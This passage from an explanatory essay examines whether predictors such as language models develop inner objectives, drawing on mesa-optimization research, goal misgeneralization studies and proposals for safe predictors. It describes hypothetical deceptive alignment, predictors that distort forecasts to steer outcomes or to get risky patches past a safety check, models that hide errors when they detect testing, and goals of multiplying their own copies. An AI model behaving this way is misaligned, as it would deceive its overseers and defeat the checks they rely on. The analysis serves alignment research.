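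Shah raised the same issue by asking what the mesa-objective would be in a system that calls a search subroutine on one subproblem after another. Wentworth said that people should retarget the outermost call, which sets the overall problem, and leave the calls on subproblems alone. But there may be no fixed goal at that level. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), nostalgebraist asks why an outermost loop with an unchanging goal should emerge. People have general abilities they can apply to many subgoals, and their larger goals often change.

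A next-word model might have accurate prediction as its final goal and adopt other targets only because they help it predict. On the separability view, this requires the model to contain a representation of that goal that someone could replace. If training has shaped every layer to predict well without creating such a representation, "it wants to predict the next word" only describes what the layers achieve, as "it minimizes squared error" does for the regression routine.

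### What "explicitly represented" requires

The 2019 definition requires an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system", and nostalgebraist relied on those words. They seem to exclude a routine that contains only the formula for the step. But representing a score is a weaker condition than being able to replace it. A network could score every path and choose the highest-scoring one, while the weights that compute the scores also serve several other functions. The score would then be explicit, but no small edit would change it alone.

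Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as the one "actively being used", but they don't require it to be replaceable. A short program from *The ground of optimization* that finds the square root of two shows why use matters. One line computes an objective, (x² − 2)², but no other line uses the result. The program takes its steps from a formula for the slope, 4x(x² − 2), which Flint derived in advance. Deleting the line that computes the objective wouldn't change those steps, but replacing the subtracted 2 in the slope formula with a 9 would make the program find 3.

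Flint counts this program as part of an optimizing system because it recovers from interference. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still converges on the right answer. He treats retargetability as one way optimizing systems differ, not a condition for being one.

A very strict reading of "explicitly" would also exclude people, whom Hubinger and colleagues use as their main example of mesa-optimizers. Critics of the definition pointed out that the brain presumably has no part that encodes one objective function for the rest to maximize. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Abram Demski argues that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" wouldn't require explicit search either.

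### Fixed criteria under distribution shift

A criterion that nobody can swap out can be just as wrong on new data. Suppose a routine must give one typical value for a list of numbers, and in training all the numbers on each list are the same, so the average and the median are always equal. Training could produce a routine that computes the average, which minimizes total squared error, or one that computes the median, which minimizes total absolute error.

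Later the routine gets the list 2, 2, 2, 2, 12, in which the 12 is a typing mistake. It returns the average, 4, although the people using it wanted 2. The answer 4 has a lower total squared error than 2 (80 against 100) but a higher total absolute error (16 against 10). The routine averaged correctly but minimized the wrong kind of error, and it would have returned the same 4 if it had read "squared error" from a replaceable part.

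If quick tuning is the test of a capability, separability may still affect how we classify the mistake. If a small edit would make the routine return the median, the mistake looks like a wrong goal, but if the routine would have to be rebuilt, it arguably lacks the capability, and the same answer, 4, counts as a capability failure. The practical difference is that a replaceable criterion needs one correction, while a built-in one needs new training on lists that contain mistakes.

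## The case that only objectives about the world count

Much of the worry about mesa-objectives concerns systems that would try to stop people from correcting them, so some people think an internal search matters only if its criterion ranks outputs by what they would bring about in the world. If the criterion ranks them by anything else, such as their fit to some data, a mistake in it just produces a bad calculation. A routine that averages a list of numbers, for example, may be minimizing the wrong kind of error, but it won't resist correction.

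### Where power-seeking comes from

In the forum discussion of the transformers that fit a line to examples, one commenter accepted that these networks run an optimization process, but argued that most of what people fear from optimizers depends on what the systems optimize. A system that picks whatever output leads to the most paperclips would give a high score to outputs that got it money or computers, or kept it switched on, because all of these would help it make more paperclips. The same goes for almost any goal about the world, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

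Fitting a line, by contrast, has a fixed best answer. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared error of the line y = wx is (2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)² = 5(2 − w)², which is lowest at w = 2. A better optimizer gets closer to 2, but once it reaches 2 it can't reduce the error further, and more money or computing power wouldn't make any other value of w fit better.

Another participant replied that the 2019 definition of an optimizer doesn't mention real-world consequences. If an optimizer had to weigh such consequences, gradient descent wouldn't qualify, because it chooses weights by their loss on the training data and doesn't compute how the trained network will affect anyone. That would be a problem for the framework, which treats training as the base optimizer.

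The commenter answered that all these things are optimizers, but that the definition doesn't pick out the dangerous ones. Minimizing (x² − 2)², the objective in Flint's square-root program, is optimization, but it is harmless. The commenter also argued that unless some part of training evaluates what different policies do in the real world, it will probably produce a network that mimics the given data, and is unlikely to find powerful new strategies. This leaves little disagreement about the word "optimizer", but it remains an open question whether a predictor could end up with a dangerous kind of criterion.

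### Solving problems and steering the world

Joar Skalse, who also worked on the 2019 framework, had already separated the two ideas in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). We call a system an optimizer if it solves an optimization problem, but also if it reliably pushes its environment in some direction, as people do. A linear program solver finds the best values for a set of quantities under fixed constraints, but it doesn't steer anything. If we connected its output to the controls of a video game, we would have no reason to expect the game to move toward any particular state. By contrast, a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked can learn to steer a game without running an internal optimization algorithm.

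Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk shift from one sense to the other. His main example is a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about software that only searches for solutions. Bostrom suggests that such software may start to plan its own search, and that the plan might begin with getting more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse saw no explanation of why a powerful search would start to choose outputs for their effects on its surroundings. He compared a computer that only solves linear programs with one that also tries to keep people from turning it off, and the first might even be the better solver.

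One commenter tried to supply the missing step. Suppose the software searches for the program that will deliver the answer soonest, scoring each by how long it would really take. The winner might be a program that uses the computer's circuits as a radio transmitter, connects to the internet through a nearby router, and buys faster hardware. The commenter agreed that the software could avoid this by scoring programs with a fixed estimate of their speed, like the step counts in complexity theory. The search would be just as powerful in both cases, but events outside the computer can improve only the real elapsed time. This supports the view that the criterion matters more than the search.

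Another reply accepted Skalse's distinction but argued that any search has an objective, and that a wrong one is enough to make goal misgeneralization possible. It said that steering the world is probably necessary only for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to protect a different goal. It added that a problem solver won't usually turn itself into a system that steers the world, but gradient descent could turn it into one. Skalse agreed with all of this. On this view, a predictor that searches can have a wrong objective without being a system that would protect it.

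Abram Demski made a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process, such as a program that tries out many designs for a bridge, can build a candidate, score it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt. Every adjustment changes what the missile can do next, and we can judge its adjustments only by imagining flights it didn't make. A chess program does both, since it examines many possible moves but can't take back the one it plays.

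The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski wasn't sure this was right. The definition excludes plants, for example, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent search or stored target, but it includes the maze network, which selects among paths on a picture and controls nothing. If a robot followed those paths, the robot and the network together would be a controller. The search would still rank paths by the picture, but the robot would succeed or fail in the actual maze.

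In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applied the distinction to what training produces. He called the mesa-optimizer of the 2019 definition a mesa-searcher, and used "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, even if it has only memorized what works. He argued that a mesa-controller is as concerning as a mesa-searcher if it is equally effective.

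Richard Ngo objected that any highly competent policy would count as a mesa-controller. Demski then proposed excluding totally myopic policies, which are roughly those that choose each output without regard to anything that comes after it. A very good question-answering policy of this kind wouldn't be steering the world, even if it were misaligned. Demski admitted that he didn't know exactly how to define "totally myopic", and the definition matters a lot for predictors.

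### What a predictor's criterion can rank

A search inside a predictor could rank several kinds of things, and a wrong criterion would do something different in each case.

| What the criterion ranks | Example | What a wrong criterion would do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a fitted model | Slopes of a line through the examples in the input | Fit the wrong line, such as one that a single typing mistake has pulled upward |
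| Candidate answers | Paths through a picture of a maze | Answer a different question well, such as how to reach something red |
| Continuations of a text | Possible next sentences | Favor text with the wrong quality, such as smooth grammar over what people would really write |
| States of the world | What readers will do after they see a forecast | Give predictions for the sake of their effects, with errors that all push in one direction |

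Only the last row meets the world-directed standard. But a network doesn't meet it merely by knowing about the world. A good forecaster of bank failures has to represent depositors, rumors and panics, and may still rank its forecasts by accuracy alone. We can write the difference as

$$\text{predict: } \arg\max_{c}\ P(c \mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{steer: } \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid \mathrm{do}(c)\big]$$

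where q is the question, c is a candidate output, U scores states of the world, and do(c) means that the network actually outputs c. Both calculations may use the same detailed model of the world. When predicting, the network asks which answer is most probable, and when steering, which answer would have the best results if it gave it.

Planning falls somewhere in between. One commenter on Skalse's post imagined writing the workings of the world into a logic puzzle and asking a very powerful solver for actions that achieve some goal. The solver would never act, but it would rank plans by what would happen if someone carried them out, not by what would happen because it printed them. Google Maps similarly picks the route that would be fastest to drive, without considering how seeing that route might change what the driver does. A plan could still be dangerous to carry out, but misleading people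 about it wouldn't improve its ranking.

Criteria in the other rows can also cause serious harm if people rely on the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a safety check in which an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, a predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and a separate program allows the patch only if the forecast meets a safety threshold. If the predictor ranks patches by how well documented they are, it will let some harmful ones through, and testers can find the problem by checking a sample of patches. If it instead ranked its answers by whether they led to more copies of itself running, most of its answers could be accurate, and its errors would be concentrated on the few patches that affected the number of copies. If it could also tell a test from real use, the errors might not appear in tests at all.

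An objective about text can also be hard to separate from one about the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a purely predictive model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can. They contrast it with an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy and so might accept a poor prediction now to make later text easier to predict. In a conversation, the later text includes the other person's replies, so this agent would be choosing its words for their effect on that person.

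### Why fixed data don't reward influence

The main argument that a predictor won't acquire a criterion about the world comes from how training scores it. Let p be a prediction, a the answer that training compares it with, and L the loss. If the answer could depend on the prediction, a small change in p would change the loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{dp}$$

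The first term is the gain from matching the answer better, and the second is the gain from changing the answer. On fixed training data, da/dp is zero, so the second term disappears and only a better match can lower the loss.

Suppose a network forecasts the chance of a bank run. The chance is 40%, but a published forecast of 95% would cause a panic and raise the chance to 95%. If r is the true chance and p the forecast, the average squared error is (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

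| Forecast | Average error on a fixed record where 40% of such banks had a run | Average error if people read the forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

On the fixed record, 40% is the better forecast. If training scored published forecasts against what happened next, it would favor 95%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training would then push the network toward causing bank runs even if it had no prior interest in them.

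Bengio and colleagues, whose training rule excludes such feedback, also plan for how to choose which forecast to publish. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as 40% and 95% would here, separate code chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect.

Participants in another forum discussion explained that the same argument applies to next-word models. Suppose two next words are equally likely, but one usually leads to text that is easier to predict. Raising the probability of that word makes the current prediction worse and doesn't improve later ones, because the text continues from whichever word is actually there.

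Training rewards some preparation for later words. At each position, the network computes information it can look up later, some of which is of little use for predicting the next word. For example, it may record which word came before the current one, so that when a phrase is repeated it can find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. One participant described such models as myopic in their actions but not in their perception. The network could therefore plan ahead internally, and there is now some evidence that text models do, even though training does not reward changing what comes next.

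### Ways such a criterion could arise anyway

The argument shows that training doesn't reward influence, but not that it removes every criterion about the world. A participant in the next-word discussion noted that training incentives don't strictly limit what a network computes, but knew of no convincing argument that a model would develop the specific goal of influencing its later text.

Training penalizes such a criterion if it distorts predictions on the training data, but the penalty is tiny when the distortion is small. Under the usual log loss, when the true chance of something is 50%, predicting 60% adds about 0.02 to the average loss. Predicting 51% adds only about 0.0002, because the added loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion. A distortion that appears only on inputs unlike the training data adds nothing to the training loss. Such a criterion could therefore survive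 training, but this doesn't explain why it would develop.

One suggestion is that a network's knowledge of itself could give it an objective about the world. A commenter on Skalse's post described a powerful system that learns to fill in hidden parts of a fixed dataset. The system might work out that it is a computer program, and that running it could affect its own data through some unintended route such as radio signals. If it used certain rules of thumb to pick predictions, it might then start choosing them for their effects on itself. The commenter wasn't very confident in this, and the argument depends mostly on those rules of thumb. A system that knew all this but still ranked its predictions by accuracy on the given data would have no reason to use the unintended route.

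A more common reply is that a model could reuse the machinery it needs for predicting people's plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect pre-trained models to contain such machinery, even if the models use it only for prediction, and think gradient descent could repurpose it fairly easily. Suppose a next-word model that has learned to predict a very helpful assistant is trained further on human ratings. It no longer needs to model that assistant in full. Training could remove everything except the assistant's core ability to optimize, which the model would then use to choose its own outputs. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on ratings remains a predictor and has only learned which kind of text to predict.

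In the dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, the forum writers habryka and dxu disagreed less about whether this could happen than about how to show it. Habryka suggested that machinery that is goal-directed about the next word might need little further training to become goal-directed about a whole task. He guessed that a lot would transfer, but said he had trouble making the argument explicit. His example was a long problem whose statement eventually drops out of the text a model can see. A model that only imitates people would repeat the statement no more often than a person would. He thought a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it to repeat the statement on purpose.

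For dxu, a goal is a short description of an outcome that replaces a long list of instructions for reaching it. Instructions are enough for playing tic-tac-toe, but a more complicated world has so many possible routes that it is simpler to specify the outcome. This explains why a network might represent goals, including those of people it predicts, but not why it would use one of them to choose its own answers. In both of these accounts, the change from representing a goal to using it comes from further training that rewards results, so they apply more to chatbots than to networks trained only on fixed data.

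### The step from a model of the world to an answer

A predictor might also acquire an objective about the world through the way it turns its world model into an output. In a forum discussion of inner misalignment in language models, one participant argued that training selects for particular predictions rather than for a good world model as such. A very capable predictor would therefore have to simulate some part of the world, find the information it needs, and put that into words. The participant expected the last two steps to eventually require general-purpose search, and saw nothing that would determine what the search aimed at. The goal "put the answer into words people understand" might be very close to "convince people of the answer", and a network could learn the second.

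Others doubted that the steps are separate. Researchers can often get a rough prediction of the next word by applying one fixed linear calculation to a language model's internal state partway through its layers. If that is all it takes to turn the internal state into an answer, there is little room for a search. One critic suspected that these models work more like an enormous collection of shallow patterns, each adding a small contribution to the prediction. The model would then have to repeat a complicated translation step for each pattern, many times in every layer.

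The first participant replied that this only moves the problem earlier, since something must still turn a model of the world into word probabilities before the linear step. But they agreed that current language models probably couldn't run a general search there, and took this as a sign that more powerful systems would need a different design, so the objection became a prediction about future networks. Besides a gap between the model and the answer, the objection also requires "convince people" to give the same outputs as "be accurate" on the training data. That is plausible if readers' approval affects the score, but much less so if training compares each word with an existing text.

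A third participant was more than 90% confident that training tends to produce mesa-optimization in some weak sense, but 75% confident that it doesn't tend to produce agents in next-word models that have had no further training. These are guesses, but they show that someone can expect internal search in predictors and still think that goals about the world are unlikely there.

### Hidden goals in two proposals for safe predictors

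*Conditioning Predictive Models* and the Scientist AI proposal aim to make powerful predictors useful without creating agents, and both have to rule out a predictor with a hidden goal of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues consider nine ways a language model might work internally. They set aside those they expect to fall behind as models improve, and only one of the rest, a deceptive agent, has a goal other than prediction. They argue that any such goal would sometimes conflict with accurate prediction. A model with such a goal would either lose accuracy, which training would penalize, or predict well on purpose to keep training from changing its goal.

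To do that, a model must care about what happens after the current output, and it must understand that it is in training. Next-word training directly rewards neither, so Hubinger and colleagues think predictors could go longer than other systems without understanding that they are in training. They don't expect this to last forever, because knowing how developers collected the training text, or how AI systems work, helps to predict some of that text.

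Hubinger and colleagues also describe a route that involves no deception. A capable predictor has to manage its own computation, for example by deciding which parts of a problem to work on. It might come to treat the rest of the world as more computing resources, and start to optimize the world in order to predict better. Its objective would still be accurate prediction, but it would now rank outputs by their effects. On the world-directed view, knowing that a predictor's goal is to predict is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe. We also have to know whether it optimizes the world to achieve that goal, and Hubinger and colleagues think that behavior alone would be very unlikely to reveal this.

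According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. The predictor in the paper's Scientist AI proposal is meant to have no choice in its answers, because each question has one correct probability given its model of the world. If it finds that probability, it can't pick a different answer in order to influence someone. In practice it will only come close, and the paper treats the remaining error as a problem to solve.

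The same work gives a simple example of a preference. A classifier trained with log loss has a preference if the loss gives double weight to one class, but not if the loss is unweighted. If the true chance of "cat" is r and mistakes on cats count twice, the best output is 2r/(1 + r), so a picture with a 50% chance of being a cat gets 67%. By the stricter standard of this section, this preference isn't an objective about the world, because the classifier would favor the answer "cat" whether or not the answer had any effect.

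In their 2026 follow-up, Bengio and colleagues also try to keep the predictor from adopting goals that appear in its data. They convert most text into records of who claimed what, so a threat of revenge becomes evidence about the person who made it. The predictor still has to model that person's wish for revenge, but it isn't trained to continue the threat.

Their safety argument then puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

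$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing. They prove the inequality from stated assumptions, but they argue that C is small on the grounds that no training signal rewards consequences. The case for a low limit therefore also depends largely on the incentive argument.

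They acknowledge that an inner optimizer might still give coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would either show up in the explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, which raise the loss. The size of the increase depends on how far the answers have to move. Suppose a safety check blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. Reporting 0.9% for an action whose true risk is 50% adds about 1.7 to the average log loss on such cases, whereas reporting 0.9% when the true risk is 1.1% adds about 0.0002. Training would therefore strongly discourage hiding a large danger that resembles the training cases, but would barely penalize a predictor for getting borderline actions past the check by slightly understating their risk.

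## The case that "wrong objective" adds nothing to "wrong prediction"

On the deflationary view, a predictor that errs on new data has generalized badly, and saying it has the wrong objective explains nothing more. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training pictures that white animals are dogs. It will call a white cat a dog, and its reliance on color fully explains the mistake. Hanada uses this classifier to explain how a mesa-optimizer can end up with the wrong objective, since in both cases what the network learned only has to agree with the loss on the training data. But if the same explanation covers both cases, it isn't clear what the word "objective" adds.

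### Bad generalization without search

In *malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett describes a lunar lander that learns in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. A landing pad is really any patch of ground with a flag on either side, but the lander learns to look for red. Its program could be a few fixed rules. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the pad is blue and a crater is red, this lander will steer competently into the crater without ever comparing one course with another.

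Barnett had already argued that "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow a term for the problem. He preferred "malign generalization", which covers any network, whether or not it searches, that does something so bad on new inputs that people would rather it had broken down. The choice of term matters in practice because a tool that looks for a search and its objective would find nothing wrong with the lander.

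We could say that the lander is mistaken about where the pad is, or that it knows where the red ground is and wants to go there. Barnett pointed out that both descriptions fit the same rules. Hubinger replied in the comments that such an agent is still optimizing, with an objective that changes from case to case. Barnett's answer resembled nostalgebraist's point that we can describe any program as optimizing something, so by this reasoning even a calculator has an objective.

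Hubinger also doubted, though he wasn't certain, that an agent could become capable enough to be dangerous without optimization. But as Barnett noted, fixed rules can use powerful searches, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris, and the fault can still lie in the rules. The maze network could likewise contain a working path-finder and a separate rule that marks red squares as exits. It's hard to say whether such a network has the wrong goal or a false belief about where the exit is.

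In a forum post on terminology, some of the researchers who trained the coin-seeking agent described a related problem with behavioral objectives. If we assume that everything a network does is optimal, the objective we infer just restates its policy. No network could then fail at its own objective, so every failure would count as a wrong goal rather than a lost skill. If we allow for mistakes, we have to decide which outputs are mistakes and which reflect odd preferences. The researchers concluded that failures lie on a spectrum between lost skill and competent pursuit of a different goal.

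In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further, arguing that a network learns many heuristics, each triggered by certain situations, and that a goal is only a summary people may find useful. They also reject the argument that a network is likely to learn a wrong goal because many wrong goals fit the training data. Their counterexample is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet networks trained this way do generalize. This weakens the 2019 inference that most mesa-optimizers would have wrong objectives. It is less reassuring about the red-door maze, where the wrong score may well be simpler than the right one.

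### Goals defined by outputs

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and his co-authors keep the word "goal" but define it without reference to search. They say a network has the wrong goal if it competently does an unintended task on new data but would do the intended one after quick tuning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also makes retained capability part of its definition.

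Shah and his co-authors accept that ordinary image classifiers can meet their definition. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise. We can interpret this as a goal of detecting snow, but a deflationist will say that "goal" then means little more than "consistent error". The definition's capability requirement does add something, because a classifier that never learned what wolves look like might not recognize them even after quick tuning, and its failure would then be one of capability.

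The example closest to a pure predictor uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and his co-authors prompted it to play a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the values of any unknown letters and gives the answer once it has them all. The prompt included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns.

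Gopher generalized correctly to problems with one and three unknowns, but it asked a needless question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. The paper describes its goal as asking at least one question before answering. Gopher could clearly do arithmetic, although not reliably. In one dialogue, when told that u was −4, it gave −4 as the value of 6 + u.

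This shows that a next-word model can competently do the wrong task without any reinforcement learning, but it is much weaker evidence about mesa-objectives. Gopher got the habit of asking first from the ten dialogues that served as its training data, so it need not carry the habit into other prompts. It's also unclear that Gopher made a bad prediction. In all ten dialogues a question comes before the answer, so another question is a reasonable guess about how the text continues. The people who wrote the prompt wanted something else, but Gopher was trained to predict text.

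### What a real inner objective would change

A defender of mesa-objectives can accept all this and still reply that "it searches by the wrong criterion" lets us predict things that "it generalizes badly" does not. In a discussion of the 2019 framework, one participant objected that an internal objective may also stop predicting behavior, for example if the system's model of the world fails on new inputs. Another answered that by looking inside we can at least learn which failures to expect, whereas a summary of past behavior doesn't indicate when it will stop being true.

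A toy example from *Goal Misgeneralization* makes the difference visible. An assistant learns to predict which flights Alice would book by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that fit her past choices. It then picks the flight with the highest score. People wrote its search, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer, but its score is learned. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which fit just as well because both times she chose a nonstop flight over flights with a stop. Suppose it now has three nonstop flights to choose from:

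| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 3, by day | −3 | 3 |
| Cost 6, by day | −6 | 6 |
| Cost 9, at night | −12 | 11 |

It picks the flight that is worst for Alice but best for somebody who likes expensive night flights. If it had looked only at the first two flights, it would have made a smaller mistake. Correcting two weights would fix this mistake and every other mistake with the same cause, and anyone can find those weights and change them.

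A predictor with an inner objective should differ in the same four ways from one that merely errs. The table shows how each difference would appear in a maze network that searches for red, and whether the wolf classifier could produce it with only a snow detector.

| Observable difference | Maze network that searches for red | Classifier that detects snow |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are correct answers to another problem | It gives a valid path to the red box | Yes, it correctly answers "is there snow?" |
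| More computation gives more of the wrong answer | It reaches red boxes that were too far away before | Not from the detector alone, which has no candidates to search |
| One change repairs many errors | Scoring paths by "exit" corrects its answers in many blue-door mazes | Yes, if it also has a usable wolf detector to switch to |
| Researchers can locate and edit the criterion | They find the scores of the candidate paths and change how they are computed | Partly, since they can edit the detector but there is no search for it to guide |

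### Correct answers to another problem

A correct answer to the wrong problem tells us more when it is less likely to occur by chance. A wolf-or-husky label matches the answer to "is there snow?" half the time by chance, so it takes ten pictures to bring the odds of a chance match down to 1 in 1,024. A path through ten junctions with two choices each reaches the same odds in one picture. We have to choose the alternative problem in advance, because we can always invent one afterwards that fits the errors. Even then, a network that fills in dead ends by a fixed rule would pass, so the result shows competence at another task but not search.

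Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test a weaker version of this, which is whether a model's errors are at least consistent. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when it answers the same question repeatedly, and variance is the part that changes. A model pursuing one wrong goal should show mostly bias. The researchers generally took at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

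Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate, step by step, an optimizer that minimizes a simple quadratic function. Variance again came to dominate the error as the networks grew. So a network trained to behave like an optimizer doesn't have to fail the way a network with the wrong objective would.

Low variance would be weak evidence of an objective, since the snow detector is also consistently wrong. If the maze network always gives the same path for the same picture, low variance would be no evidence at all. Researchers would have to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the color of the walls, and see whether the path still ended at the red box.

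### More computation, more error

More computation should help, or at least not harm, a network that has the right target but fails to reach it, whereas it can make a network with the wrong target perform worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a similar effect, in which a better world model makes a planner more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. This difference is hard to test on a predictor with a fixed stack of layers, because there is no simple way to let it search for longer. It would be easier to test on a network that repeats the same layers.

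Extra computation can also increase errors for other reasons. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematics. With five such distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This decline is not a reason to think the model had a goal of miscounting fruit. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but wrong features, and a few worked examples largely corrected this.

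Belrose and Pope raise the opposite difficulty, that a system can have an inner score without coherently pursuing what the score is meant to measure. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that if N is very large, the system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They argue that the planner need not have the goal of avoiding lawsuits, however hard it searches.

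But more search still gives more of the wrong answer in this example. The planner selects whatever the classifier rates as safe, so it is a mistake to name the criterion after what people wanted it to measure. Similarly, if the maze network's "red" score also responds to bright orange, a longer search might lead to an orange box. We could predict that from the score the network computes, but not from the label "find red".

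### One change that repairs many errors

If the maze network learned a separate habit for each kind of maze, people would have to correct the habits one by one. If it uses a single criterion for every maze, replacing "red" with "exit" in that criterion should correct its answers in new mazes without further training. Success would be good evidence that the errors have a common cause.

The cause needn't be a search criterion. In Barnett's lander, we could replace the red detector with one that looks for ground between two flags, and the same thruster rules would guide the lander to the blue pad. A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because the maze network may have no representation of "exit" to switch to, or it may never generate paths to blue doors, as Shah warned about changing a search's target.

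### Finding and editing the criterion

The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing one internal value can partly redirect a maze-solving network. But that value marks where the target is, so changing it may be more like giving the network a false belief than a new goal.

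Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals can be found this way. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to another classifier, which identified each network's task no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

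The experiment is a weak objection to studying one maze network closely. Its detector had to recognize a goal across many networks from their weights alone, whereas researchers with a single network can choose its inputs and watch and alter what it computes. Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument with the example of a mouse that looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. Similarly, as long as every exit is red, a score that responds to red could reasonably be called a score for exits.

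To rule out a simple shortcut, researchers would need to find both the alternatives the network compares and the criterion it uses to rank them. For example, they might show that the maze network works out the path to the blue door, scores it below the path to the red box, and reverses that order when they edit the score. A snow detector or a rule that fills in dead ends couldn't do this, because neither works out a second path to compare.

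## Do predictors run an optimizer on their input?

Work on in-context learning has come closest to finding a criterion inside a predictor. In in-context learning, a network improves at a task by using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A language model given the lines "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt:" will probably answer "Cairo", although nobody retrained it to name capitals. One explanation is that the network fits a small model to the examples as it reads them, and uses that model to answer. If it fits the model by gradient descent, training has produced a second optimizer that runs on the input.

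### A gradient step as an attention sum

The networks in question are transformers. They turn each piece of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, each position computes a query from its vector, and every position up to that one supplies a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key to measure how well they match, weights the values by these matches, and adds the total to the position's vector. Standard transformers first pass the matches through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this out, so what the layer adds is just

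$$\sum_i \text{value}_i \times (\text{key}_i \cdot \text{query})$$

Suppose the input contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict y at x = 3. We can fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on the loss ½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)². As before, each step changes w by η(y − wx)x, summed over both examples. At w = 0 the errors are 2 and 4. With a step size of η = 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1, so the line predicts y = 3 at x = 3.

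Now let an attention layer use each example's x as the key, its y as the value, and the new x as the query. If its weights also contain the factor 0.1, it outputs

$$0.1 \times (2\cdot 1\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 2\cdot 3) = 3$$

This is the same calculation with the final multiplication by 3 moved inside the brackets, so the two agree for any set of examples.

A second gradient step starts from errors of 1 and 2, raises w to 1.5 and predicts 4.5. A second attention layer can do the same if the first has also subtracted its predictions from the examples' y-values, leaving 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the earlier 3. Each further step halves the distance to 6, the exact least-squares answer. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) bases its account on changing the data in this way instead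 of the weight. The layers never compute w or the loss, so nostalgebraist objected that they contain no target anyone could replace.

### From examples to sequences

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to networks that predict the next element of a sequence. The small model is now a matrix Φ that turns each element s into a prediction of the one after it. When the network has seen t elements, the loss of the small model is

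$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \|^2$$

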